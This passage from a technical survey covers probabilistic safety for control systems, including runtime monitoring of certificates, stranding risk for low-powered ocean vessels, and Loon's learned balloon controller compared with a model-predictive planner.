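The two approaches differ in that check. A certificate requires the equations of motion, a limit on how abruptly they change, and the noise distribution. It then covers every starting state, with no time limit. Legged robots rarely meet these requirements, because their motion changes suddenly when a foot hits the ground. The estimate works for such robots, but its error in any particular state is unknown. Thousands of rollouts can check one state but provide little information about others. If the samples come from a simulator, the estimate also depends on a model, though nobody has to write that model down as equations.

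When engineers lack reliable equations for a machine, they can learn a model from data and certify a policy for that model. A Bayesian neural network suits this purpose because it keeps a probability distribution over its weights and can represent uncertainty where data are scarce. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (2026) cites research on reach-avoid probabilities for such networks.

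A safety proof that averages over uncertain weights can underestimate the risk if it draws new weights at every step. Suppose the model gives a 10% probability that a robot's motors are weak, and weak motors for three steps in a row cause a fall. Drawing new weights at every step gives a fall probability of 0.1³, or 0.001. But the real motors are either weak for the whole run or not at all, so the correct probability is 0.1, a hundred times higher.

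*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) tests a certificate's assumptions once the machine is in service. The monitor starts with an imaginary fortune of 1 and bets at each step that W will rise by more than the certificate allows. If the certificate is valid, the bets cannot make money on average, so the fortune is a supermartingale. The monitor raises an alarm if the fortune reaches 20. By the same argument as before, the chance of a false alarm under a valid certificate is at most 5%, however long the monitor runs.

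One example is a robot that climbs a hill and, according to its certificate, slips back in a quarter of its steps. If the monitor stakes half its fortune on each step, a slip multiplies the fortune by 1.375 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.875. The expected fortune stays constant exactly when the probability of a slip is a quarter. If the real robot slips half the time, the fortune typically reaches 20 after about 30 steps.

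Many violations are harder to detect because they occur only in some states. In a simulated building that lost 8% of its heating, a monitor that gave more weight to past observations from similar states raised an alarm in all 50 runs, after a median of 3,043 observations. Monitors that treated all observations equally or favoured recent ones never raised an alarm. In another test, Giacobbe and colleagues weakened a controller by 5%, which violated the certificate at every step, but each monitor detected this in fewer than half of the 50 runs. When they weakened it by 20%, every monitor raised an alarm in every run.

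## A vessel weaker than the error in its ocean forecast

Proving or estimating the probability that a system stays safe requires either the distribution of the noise or samples of it. A low-powered vessel on the open ocean has neither a useful bound on its disturbance nor a distribution for it. In *Stranding Risk for Underactuated Vessels in Complex Ocean Currents*, Doering, Wiggert and colleagues (2023) studied a vessel that moves through the water at 0.1 metres per second, in currents of up to 1.4 metres per second. Forecasts of those currents are typically wrong by 0.2 metres per second, twice the vessel's own speed through the water.

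Engineers accept such a weak motor because the power needed to push a vessel through water grows with the cube of its speed. Moving at a tenth of the speed takes a thousandth of the power, which makes long missions practical for craft such as the company Phykos's floating seaweed farms. The vessel drifts with the currents and uses its motor to move from one to another. A day of thrust moves it 8.6 kilometres, which is sometimes enough to reach a current flowing in a different direction.

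The main danger is stranding, which Doering and colleagues define as entering water less than 150 metres deep. They first simulated 10,000 unpowered vessels drifting off California and Mexico. Of these, 1.67% stranded within 10 days and 5.04% within 90. The true 90-day figure is probably higher, because the simulation stopped tracking the nearly 19% of vessels that left the region.

### Why the worst-case safe set is empty

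Suppose the forecast is for still water, and the disturbance is a forecast error of up to 0.2 metres per second in any direction. If the vessel heads away from the shallows at 0.1 metres per second, the worst error still carries it towards them at a net 0.1 metres per second, or 8.6 kilometres per day. It then strands within 10 days from any starting point less than 86 kilometres away, and eventually from any starting point at all.

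A forecast current flowing away from the shallows could delay this, but ocean forecasts end after 5 to 10 days. Also, 0.2 is a typical error rather than a maximum, so a realistic bound would be even less favourable. Nor can the vessel be guaranteed to reach a target, because the worst error can always push it back faster than it advances.

The drone beside the wall also faced gusts twice as strong as its control, but its gusts had a known probability, so one could calculate how often it would crash. The main ocean forecasting services publish a single prediction without probabilities. Wiggert (2023), in *Towards Operating Underactuated Robotic Systems by Going With the Flow*, argues that a probabilistic guarantee would require strong assumptions about the forecast error and an oversimplified model of the ocean.

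### A value that measures time to the target

Doering and colleagues instead plan as if each forecast were correct, and replan often. They compute their controller rather than training it, since the vessel's position has only two coordinates and a grid can hold the value function. This avoids training errors, but a network trained on the grid's values would have the same problem as the grid, because even perfect training targets would describe the forecast ocean rather than the real one.

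The method is called multi-time reachability. It minimises a cost J, so low values are good here:

J = distance from the target at the final time T − time spent in the target before T.

In the model, a vessel that enters the target or an obstacle stays there. J then has three possible meanings:

- If J is negative, the vessel can reach the target, and its earliest arrival time is T + J.
- If J is positive, the vessel cannot reach the target by time T, and J is the closest it can get.
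- If J is infinite, the vessel will strand whatever it does.

For example, if T is 240 hours and J is −72 at hour 48, the vessel can arrive at hour 168, after another 120 hours.

Ordinary reachability fixes the arrival time in advance. *Navigating Underactuated Agents by Hitchhiking Forecast Flows* (Wiggert, Doshi and colleagues, 2022) explains that a late arrival time lets the vessel loiter, while one that is too early makes it favor short-term progress at the expense of the whole journey. Multi-time reachability finds the earliest arrival from every position and starting time in a single computation.

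The equation for J follows from dynamic programming. Outside the target and the obstacles, no cost accumulates, so J stays constant along the best path. If v is the current, u the vessel's own velocity and Δ a short time,

J(x,t) = min over u of J( x + (v + u)Δ, t + Δ ).

To first order in Δ, the right-hand side is

J(x,t) + Δ( ∂J/∂t + ∇J · v + min over u of ∇J · u ).

The vessel lowers J fastest by pointing its full speed u_max directly against the slope ∇J, which makes the last term −u_max |∇J|. Subtracting J from both sides and dividing by Δ gives

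∂J/∂t = −∇J · v + u_max |∇J|.

Doering and colleagues print this equation without ∇J in the current term and with a minus sign before u_max. Wiggert's dissertation repeats the misprint, although the general equation in an earlier chapter of the dissertation leads to the form above.

A simple case confirms the signs. If a current of 0.4 metres per second flows straight towards the target, the vessel travels at 0.5 metres per second and needs 2 seconds per metre, so |∇J| is 2. The right-hand side is 2 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 2 = 1, which is correct because waiting one second in the same place delays arrival by one second. With a minus sign before u_max, the result would be 0.6.

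Inside the target, ∂J/∂t is 1, since each passing second leaves one second less to spend there. Inside an obstacle, J is infinite, which the computer represents with a very large number.

### Replanning on two timescales

A computer solves the equation once a day, when a new forecast arrives. Every ten minutes, the vessel looks up the slope of J at its actual position and steers directly down it. A forecast error of 0.2 metres per second moves the vessel 120 metres from its predicted position in ten minutes, and 17 kilometres in a day if the error keeps the same direction. The value function already covers all these positions, so looking up the slope is equivalent to replanning the rest of the journey.

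If the forecast is perfect, this policy is guaranteed never to strand a vessel that has a safe route. The guarantee doesn't hold for real forecasts, with which the policy has been tested only in simulation.

Wiggert and colleagues tested the policy without obstacles on 837 journeys in the Gulf of Mexico, with realistic forecast errors. It reached the target in 82.3% of them, compared with 67.1% for a vessel that followed waypoints along each day's planned path. Following waypoints wastes the motor's small thrust on returning to a route that may no longer be the best. Steering straight for the target and ignoring the forecast succeeded in 77.9%, so using the forecast raised the success rate by only 4.4 percentage points.

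### Results of 1,146 missions

Doering and colleagues then added shallow water as an obstacle and simulated 1,146 missions in the same region as the drifting study. They chose targets within 3 degrees (about 330 kilometres) of shallow water to make stranding more likely. Each mission ended when the vessel reached the target or stranded, or after 240 hours of travel.

They compared the new controller with several others. Two of these had a simple switch that steered the vessel directly away from shallow water whenever it came within 20 kilometres. Another planned against a small worst-case disturbance.

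| Controller | Stranded | Reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacles in the value | 0.96% (11 missions) | 37.26% |
| Obstacles in the value, with switch | 1.31% (15) | 37.17% |
| Obstacles in the value, small disturbance bound | 1.92% (22) | 33.16% |
| No obstacles in the value, with switch | 2.53% (29) | 36.82% |
| No obstacles in the value | 4.71% (54) | 36.91% |
| Drifting | 4.89% (56) | 2.53% |

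Doering and colleagues write that the safer controllers had higher stranding rates than the one without obstacles, but their table and statistical tests show the reverse.

When the value function left out obstacles, the vessel stranded almost as often as one with no motor, because the planner treated a route across the shallows like any other. The switch prevented nearly half of these strandings. But it depends only on distance, and at 20 kilometres from the shallows the vessel needs more than two days of thrust to double that distance. A value function that includes obstacles also accounts for where the currents will carry the vessel, so the vessel can start avoiding a dangerous current much earlier. Adding the switch to this value function brought no improvement.

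Planning against a small disturbance made the results worse, though the difference between 11 and 22 strandings could be partly due to chance. With a disturbance of up to d, the last term of the equation becomes (u_max − d)|∇J|, which amounts to planning for a slower vessel. The paper gives d as 0.1 metres per second, which would leave the planner no thrust, while Wiggert's dissertation gives 0.05, which would leave half. With the realistic value of 0.2, the term would be negative. The smaller bounds don't cover the real error, and they probably make the planner reject routes that the vessel could have taken. In the Gulf of Mexico, Wiggert and colleagues added a bound of 0.05 to a controller based on ordinary reachability, and the success rate hardly changed (78.6% with the bound, 79.1% without).

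The success rate of 37% is far below the 82.3% in the Gulf, mainly because the missions were harder. With perfect knowledge of the currents, they would have taken 120 to 216 hours, so some left only 24 hours to spare. The Gulf missions would have taken 20 to 120 hours, with a limit of 150. Doering and colleagues ignored obstacles when checking that each target was reachable, so some missions may have been impossible to complete safely. The vessels were also closer to shore, where tidal currents are stronger, and the forecasts did not include tides.

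Avoiding the shallows did not reduce the success rate, which was slightly higher when the value function included obstacles. Most of the missions that did not succeed ran out of time, and those vessels were still afloat after 10 days but could have stranded later. Over nine such missions in a row, with the same independent risk each time, a vessel's chance of stranding would be about 8%.

### What past currents can show

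Both the "forecasts" and the "true" currents in these missions were hindcasts, reconstructions of past currents that use measurements collected afterwards. The controller planned with hindcasts from one ocean model, HYCOM, while the currents that moved the vessel came from another, Copernicus. The difference between the two models was about 0.2 metres per second, close to the forecast error that oceanographers have measured with drifting buoys.

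The success rate depends heavily on using different models for the forecasts and the true currents. When Wiggert and colleagues used HYCOM for both in the Gulf of Mexico, the forecast error was unrealistically small and the success rate rose to 99.0%.

But two errors of the same average size can have different patterns. Wiggert notes that both models leave out small-scale effects and make systematic errors, and that buoy measurements cover only about 0.1% of the ocean data. If both models miss the same eddy near a reef, the simulated vessel will never encounter that eddy. The simulation also leaves out wind and waves, so only the current and the motor move the vessel.

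The simulations are good evidence that including obstacles helps, since all the controllers faced the same missions and currents. They are weaker evidence that a real vessel would strand in about 1% of missions. Even in simulation, 11 strandings are compatible with a true rate of 0.5% to 1.7%. Wiggert reported in 2023 that sea trials with Phykos were under way off San Francisco.

### Keeping a group together

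Vessels that work in groups must also avoid colliding or drifting out of radio range. Hoischen, Wiggert and Tomlin (2023), in *Safe Connectivity Maintenance of Underactuated Multi-Agent Networks in Dynamic Oceanic Environments*, simulated groups of 30 vessels with the same 0.1 metres per second of thrust, in currents of 0.3 to 2. Each vessel combines two velocities:

u = α × (safety velocity) + (1 − α) × (velocity towards the target).

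The safety velocity comes from a penalty on the distance z between two vessels,

κR / ( z(R − z) ),

where R is the radio range of 9 kilometres and κ is a positive constant. The penalty is lowest at 4.5 kilometres and becomes infinite as the vessels meet or reach the edge of radio range. Each vessel adds up the penalties for its neighbours and heads in the direction that reduces the total fastest. The weight α approaches 1 as the total becomes steeper, so safety takes over when a collision or a lost connection is close. Vessels already out of range feel a weaker pull back towards the group.

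Hoischen and colleagues prove that the group stays connected and free of collisions if each vessel's thrust can offset the difference between its motion and the average motion of the others. A current of 1.5 metres per second is harmless if it carries the whole group along. If one vessel is in a current of 1.5 metres per second and the others are in currents of 1.2, the difference of 0.3 is three times what its motor can correct, and the guarantee may not hold.

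They ran 1,000 missions in which all the vessels in a group headed for the same target. For imperfect forecasts, the table gives the share of missions with at least one collision (two vessels within 100 metres) or lost connection.

| Controller | Collision | Lost connection | Average closest distance of the group to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each vessel plans alone | 39.1% | 70.5% | 10.55 km |
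| Reactive rules | 0% | 58% | 10.84 km |
| Blended velocities | 0.7% | 9.9% | 13.96 km |

The blended controller kept far more groups connected, but they stayed about 3 kilometres further from the target. It lost connections at the same rate whether the vessels planned with the forecast or the true currents, because the safety velocity depends only on the vessels' positions.

### Planning over several forecasts

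If several forecasts disagree, a planner can weigh them against each other instead of trusting one. Valyou, Brandman and Lee (2026), in *Optimal mean-time path planning for unmanned underwater vehicles*, give each forecast a probability p and look for the path with the shortest average travel time,

p₁T₁ + p₂T₂ + … + pₙTₙ,

where T₁ is the time the path would take if the first forecast were correct, and so on.

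In an invented example, a vehicle that moves at 1 metre per second through the water has to travel 9 kilometres. Two equally likely forecasts predict a current of 0.5 metres per second, one with the vehicle and one against it. The direct route takes 6,000 seconds under one forecast and 18,000 under the other, an average of 12,000. A 10.5-kilometre detour through still water takes 10,500 seconds under both, so it is faster on average. A planner that averaged the currents first would calculate zero current on the direct route, estimate a travel time of 9,000 seconds and wrongly choose that route.

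Valyou and colleagues solve a system of Hamilton-Jacobi equations, one for the average time and one for the travel time under each forecast. In their tests, the best path lay between those for the individual forecasts when the travel times were similar. When two forecasts predicted whirlpools moving in opposite directions, the best path resembled neither forecast's own.

The method does not yet work for the weak vessel, because it assumes that the vehicle is faster than every current. Its speed over the ground in a chosen direction is

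a + √( s² − b² ),

where s is its speed through the water, a is the current along that direction and b is the current across it. With s = 0.1 and b = 0.2, the number under the root is negative, which means the vessel cannot hold the course at all. The method also has no obstacles yet, and a path with a good average can still be very bad under one of the forecasts. Valyou and colleagues tested it on artificial currents with two to five forecasts.

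Measurements made along the way could improve a single forecast. Wiggert describes a student project that used a vessel's drift to correct the forecast around it, reducing the error by up to 35%. That would reduce an error of 0.2 metres per second to 0.13, still more than the motor can overcome. Another student project used the corrected forecasts and the multi-time value function as inputs to a reinforcement learning policy, which was rewarded for progress in that value. The policy performed slightly but significantly better than steering down the value function directly.

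## Stratospheric balloons and a learned policy compared with planning

The ocean vessel had a weak motor, but a stratospheric balloon has no sideways propulsion and drifts with the wind. It can control only its altitude. Winds at different altitudes often blow in different directions, so the balloon can navigate by rising or sinking to a wind that blows the way it needs to go (*Skysail*, 2026). The usual task is station-keeping, which means staying within 50 kilometres of a point on the ground, for example to provide a mobile phone signal there.

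Suppose the wind blows east at 5 metres per second at one altitude and west at 10 at another. A balloon that spends two-thirds of its time in the first wind and one-third in the second has no average drift. It has to keep switching, because the east wind alone would carry it across the 100-kilometre-wide circle in 5.6 hours. If every wind the balloon can reach blows east at 5 metres per second or more, no policy can keep it inside for longer than that. A balloon that leaves the circle can come back, so researchers score policies by the share of time spent within the radius.

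Traditional balloons release gas to descend and drop ballast to ascend, and eventually run out of both. The balloons in this section use air as ballast. The documentation of the Balloon Learning Environment, a public simulator, describes an electric pump that forces air into the balloon to make it heavier. Pumping air in to descend takes much more energy than letting it out to ascend, which takes almost none. Solar panels power the pump by day and batteries at night. Greaves and Castro (2022) report in *The Balloon Learning Environment* that learned policies descend in the afternoon, which stores energy so that the balloons can ascend after dark using little power.

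### Correcting a forecast during flight

The balloon has a forecast for every altitude but can measure the wind only at its own location. According to the US Naval Research Laboratory's *RLHAB*, another balloon simulator, forecast wind directions are occasionally wrong by up to 180 degrees. Forecasts also typically give only 5 to 10 values over a 10-kilometre range of altitudes.

A Gaussian process, the method that estimated the quadrotor's disturbance from flight data, can improve the forecast by learning its error from measurements along the balloon's path. Suppose the forecast wind is 7 metres per second at every altitude, but the balloon measures 5, an error of −2. The Gaussian process might predict an error of −1.8 slightly higher up and −0.3 two kilometres higher, so the corrected winds there are 5.2 and 6.7.

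The ocean vessel handled forecast errors by replanning from its actual position. A balloon can do the same, and it can also visit new altitudes to improve its estimate of the winds there.

### Project Loon's learned controller

Loon, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, used balloons to carry mobile phone equipment to places with poor coverage. Its engineers had spent years refining a hand-written controller called StationSeeker. *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Candido, 2020), written by Loon's chief technology officer, describes the learned controller that replaced StationSeeker.

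Loon had thought planning would take too much computation. With three possible actions (up, down or stay) every three minutes, a two-day flight has 3⁹⁶⁰ possible action sequences, a number with 459 digits. Candido writes that treating the problem as a search led to poor solutions, even with methods to narrow the search. Reinforcement learning moves most of the computation to training, so a computer only has to run the trained network during the flight.

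The method was distributional reinforcement learning, which predicts a range of possible future rewards for each action instead of only the average. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning*, give the details of the network, which had seven hidden layers of 600 units and described each action's future with 51 quantiles. The 90% quantile, for example, is the total that the future reward has a 90% chance of staying below. If e is the observed outcome minus the network's estimate, the basic loss for the quantile at level q is

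- q × e if the estimate was too low;
- (1 − q) × |e| if it was too high.

For q = 0.9, the loss is nine times as large for an estimate that is too low as for one that is too high by the same amount. The loss is therefore smallest when 90% of outcomes are below the estimate. The "observed outcome" is the reward for the current step plus the discounted quantiles that the network predicts for the best action at the next step.

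In the standard version of this method, the policy averages the quantiles and takes the action with the highest average. Predicting a distribution can make learning more effective, but it does not make the policy cautious, because a rare disaster affects the choice of action only by lowering the average.

Saunders, Prenevost and colleagues (2023), in *Resource-Constrained Station-Keeping for Helium Balloons using Reinforcement Learning*, give Loon's reward for distance. It is 1 within 50 kilometres of the station, and at a greater distance x it is

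0.4 × 2^(−(x − 50)/H),

where H is the distance over which the reward halves. The drop from 1 to 0.4 at the edge makes staying inside clearly better, and the gradual decline beyond it gives a balloon outside the circle a reason to return. A further term discourages heavy power use.

This training target is a task reward. Engineers did not compute a safe set or a safety value, and the distance reward is the same for a balloon about to burst as for a healthy one. Separate safety layers, which work like simple safety filters, protected the balloon. The simulator's documentation lists four kinds of critical failure: running out of power, flying too low, and having too much or too little pressure inside the balloon. A layer guards against each but cannot prevent every failure in extreme conditions. The battery layer, for instance, stops the pump when the charge falls below 2.5% and allows it to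 run again above 5%.

Loon trained the network on tens of millions of simulated flight hours. The simulated winds combined historical weather data with simplex noise, a random pattern that changes smoothly over space and time. The noise represented forecast errors, so the policy learned to steer when the forecast was wrong.

### Thirty-nine days over the Pacific

In July 2019, Loon flew a balloon over Peru with an early version of the learned controller, while StationSeeker controlled a second balloon nearby. The learned controller kept its balloon closer to the target throughout the test. Because each controller flew only one balloon, the test mainly showed that a policy trained in simulation could work in the real stratosphere.

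A later version, Perciatelli44, steered a group of balloons over the equatorial Pacific for 39 days, a total of nearly 3,000 flight hours. Candido reports that it kept the balloons within 50 kilometres of the target more often than StationSeeker did and used less power. StationSeeker tended to steer balloons straight for the centre, and they overshot and had to turn back. Perciatelli44 moved them less and often kept them near the edge of the circle, saving power for when they drifted out.

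This hardware test is far larger than most of the earlier cases, which involved only a few minutes of flying or walking, and Loon chose a place where StationSeeker was known to do very well. But the 3,000 flight hours are not independent tests, because balloons near the same station share the same weather. They also cover only one region and less than six weeks of winds.

Loon adopted the learned controller for normal operations. *Loon Library* (Alexander, Alvidrez and colleagues, 2021) reports that flight engineers supervised the automated fleet around the clock. Loon closed in 2021 because its business had not become viable, and it published its technical results.

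### A planner for the same balloon

In 2022, Google released the Balloon Learning Environment with StationSeeker and Perciatelli44. The simulator generates forecasts with a neural network trained on historical winds, then adds noise to produce the "true" winds. Perciatelli44 had trained for 40 days in Loon's own simulator, and Google trained it for another 14 million steps in the new simulator before release.

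Pasetsky, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *High-Altitude Balloon Station-Keeping with First Order Model Predictive Control*, used the simulator to test whether planning was really impractical. Their planner works as follows:

1. Simulate a full ascent and a full descent to find how long the balloon takes to reach each altitude.
2. Create 100 plans that each head for a random altitude between 15.4 and 19.1 kilometres and stay near it. Add the previous plan and one that hardly changes altitude.
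3. Choose the plan with the lowest predicted cost and improve it with up to 100 rounds of gradient descent.
4. Carry out the first 72 minutes of this 12-hour plan, then start again.

Gradient descent avoids the huge search that worried the Loon team. Pasetsky and colleagues rewrote the simulator so that a computer can calculate how a small change in each of the plan's 240 actions would affect the total cost. Gradient descent then uses these calculations to adjust all the actions together instead of trying every combination.

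The cost at each step is

x² + y² + 2,500 p,

where x and y are the distances from the station in kilometres, east-west and north-south. The battery penalty p is close to 0 when the charge is above 15% and close to 1 when it is below 5%. A nearly empty battery therefore costs about as much as being 50 kilometres from the station.

In the main comparison, the planner and Perciatelli44 had the same wind information: the corrected winds directly above and below the balloon. The planner assumed that these winds would stay the same for 12 hours, wherever the balloon drifted. This assumption is false, but frequent replanning limits the resulting errors.

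### Results of 10,000 trials

Pasetsky and colleagues ran both controllers through the same 10,000 simulated two-day flights. In the table, a power-safety violation means the charge fell low enough to trigger the battery layer.

| | Planner | Perciatelli44 |
|---|---|---|
| Time within 50 km | 39.43% | 31.78% |
| Average score on Perciatelli44's own reward | 513 | 426 |
| Average power-safety violations | 8.70 | 22.14 |
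| Computation per step | 0.131 s | 0.0011 s |

The planner kept the balloon in range for 1.8 more hours per day than the learned policy, or about 7.5 percentage points more of the time. This difference is too large to be due to chance, since the 95% confidence intervals extend only about 0.6 percentage points either way. The planner needed no training, and although it used 119 times as much computation per step, each step still took only 0.13 seconds of the three minutes between actions.

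The planner used the simulator's own model of the balloon, an advantage it would not have with a real balloon. It still beat Perciatelli44 when given a much simpler model that held the temperature, volume and battery charge fixed. It also won with a single random starting plan instead of 100. It lost only when it looked just 90 minutes ahead or replanned every 9.6 hours.

The planner did worse when it looked 24 hours ahead than 12, probably because the assumption of constant winds becomes less accurate with time. It did better with only the corrected winds at the balloon's position than with the full uncorrected forecast, even though the latter includes how winds change over distance and time.

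Planning by random sampling was much less successful. Pasetsky and colleagues tested model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which simulates 512 random plans and averages them, giving more weight to those with lower costs. Over 1,000 trials, it kept the balloon in range 30.1% of the time, about the same as Perciatelli44, but 92 trials ended early because the pressure in the balloon became too high. MPPI used the main planner's cost function, which has no term for pressure.

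Neither the main planner nor Perciatelli44 had such a failure in those 1,000 trials, so their failure rate is at most 0.3% per two-day flight, at 95% confidence. At a rate of 0.3%, a balloon that stays up for 300 days, as Loon's often did, would have a 36% chance of failure. A thousand trials without a failure are therefore weak evidence of safety over a balloon's lifetime, even if the simulator is accurate.

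Perciatelli44 is also not the best learned policy. A version with further training reportedly reached about 38% in Google's launch material, while Agarwal and colleagues' results imply about 34%. Taken at face value, these scores would reduce the planner's lead from 7.7 percentage points to between 1.4 and 5.4. But they are hard to compare with the planner's score because the policy has no official release and, according to the Balloon Learning Environment's *Benchmark Results*, Google tested it on a smaller set of flights than the other controllers.

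### Why the learned policy did worse

The planner scored higher than Perciatelli44 on the reward Perciatelli44 was trained on, even though the planner was minimising a different cost. Pasetsky and colleagues therefore reject a badly chosen reward as the explanation for Perciatelli44's weaker performance. Both controllers had the same corrected winds, so poor wind information does not explain it either.

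The remaining explanations are that the network cannot represent a good long-term strategy or that it only needs more training. Pasetsky and colleagues say their experiments do not show which is correct.

Agarwal and colleagues' earlier results suggest that training is at least part of the problem. More training improved Perciatelli44 without changing the network's structure, so the released version had not reached the network's limit. They also trained an identical network from scratch, which did particularly badly, but its 50,000 simulated flights amounted to about 2.4 million flight hours, compared with the tens of millions that Loon used. But a different network, with a memory of earlier observations, also surpassed Perciatelli44 after learning from it. Memory could help because the balloon never sees the whole wind field at once. These results don't show how close a fully trained network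 could get to the planner's performance.

Pasetsky and colleagues propose training Perciatelli44's network to imitate the planner. If the copy performed as well as the planner, the network would be capable enough and its original training must have been at fault. Otherwise, they would conclude that the network is too limited.

Success would be easier to interpret than failure, because the copy could fail from compounding errors even if the network could represent the planner's strategy. Having the planner label the states the copy reaches, as in DAgger, would reduce this problem.

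Another difficulty is that the planner follows each plan for 72 minutes. An hour into a plan, its action depends on hour-old wind estimates that are not part of the network's input. The experiment would be fairer if the planner made a new plan for every state it labelled. No such experiment has settled the question, and the planner's actions would not be a formal solution to the safety problem.

### Three times the usual noise

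Pasetsky and colleagues also tested the two controllers with larger forecast errors. They calculated the true wind as

true wind = forecast + μ × noise,

where μ = 1 is the simulator's usual noise level. As μ increased, the planner lost its advantage, and at about μ = 3 Perciatelli44 became the better controller.

This kind of robustness test is useful because it can reveal weaknesses that do not appear under the conditions a controller was designed for. However, the noise level at which the ranking changes is uncertain. Each level had only 100 trials, and the spread of the main results suggests that an average over 100 trials is accurate only to about 6 percentage points. Testing both controllers in the same winds makes the estimated difference between them more precise, but by an unknown amount.

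Pasetsky and colleagues compare the controllers only at the same noise level, because stronger noise changes the winds and could create new opposing winds that help a balloon stay in place.

They suggest that the planner did worse because it treats its wind estimates as exact. An invented one-dimensional example shows how this can reverse the ranking of two plans. Plan A is predicted to leave the balloon 10 kilometres from the station, but its winds are poorly known, so the error has a standard deviation of 15μ kilometres. Plan B is predicted to leave the balloon 30 kilometres away, with a standard deviation of 5μ kilometres. The average squared distance is the sum of the squares of the predicted distance and the standard deviation.

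| | Cost assumed by the planner | Average cost, μ = 1 | Average cost, μ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 100 | 325 | 2,125 |
| Plan B | 900 | 925 | 1,125 |

The planner chooses A in both cases, which is right at the usual noise level but wrong when μ is above 2. Searching through many plans makes the problem worse, because the plan with the lowest predicted cost is often one for which the planner has predicted overly favourable winds. Pasetsky and colleagues suggest including the Gaussian process's uncertainty in the cost, which would let the planner account for such errors, but they have not tested this.

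The proposed explanation for Perciatelli44's robustness is also untested. The controller's inputs cap wind speed, so the network receives the same value for extreme winds as for strong ones and does not have to respond to numbers far outside its training data. But Loon's training may already have included such extreme winds, which could also explain the robustness. Retraining the network without the cap, or with different amounts of noise, could distinguish between the two explanations.

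A balloon operator could also use both controllers, planning when measured winds are close to the forecast and switching to the learned policy when they are not. The noise test suggests that this might work, but switching would need its own test because the 72-minute plans and the learned policy could conflict.

### How the test winds affect the score

All of these percentages depend on where and when the simulated balloons fly. For example, *Newsletter* 182 (2025) of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) shows the winds along one line of longitude on 15 July 2021. Wind direction varied with altitude near the equator and at northern middle latitudes. In the southern hemisphere, where it was winter, the direction hardly varied, so a balloon there would have had few useful winds to choose from.

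Suppose a policy stays in range 60% of the time in varied winds and 5% of the time in uniform ones. The same policy would average 54.5% in a season when nine flights in ten have varied winds, and 21.5% in a season when only three in ten do. Two policies can also look almost equally good in a season of uniform winds, because neither can do much to stay in range.

The Balloon Learning Environment trials took place within 10 degrees of the equator, on random dates from 2011 to 2014, so they cover all seasons but only a region where winds tend to be varied. Even within this region, scores depend on which flights are included. In the first 1,000 trials, the planner scored 37.1% and Perciatelli44 scored 29.6%, both more than 2 percentage points below their scores over all 10,000. The gap between them hardly changed, so the comparison is more reliable than either score.

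Comparisons between studies are much less reliable. Saunders and colleagues trained a policy for cheap latex balloons that release helium and drop sand. The policy kept them within 50 kilometres of their target for 25% of three-day flights, which they describe as consistent with Loon's results. They used winds at one place near the equator, chosen because its winds are varied. The data covered only November 2022 to January 2023 because winds change so much with the seasons. The balloon, flight length and winds all differed from those in the 10,000 trials, so the gap between 25% and 31.78% does not show which policy is better.

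The planner's lead is likewise an average over four years of equatorial winds. A test that grouped flights by season and by the variety of available winds would show whether the planner does better in all conditions or mainly when there are many winds to choose from. Those results would be more useful than the overall average to an operator keeping a balloon over one place for one month.
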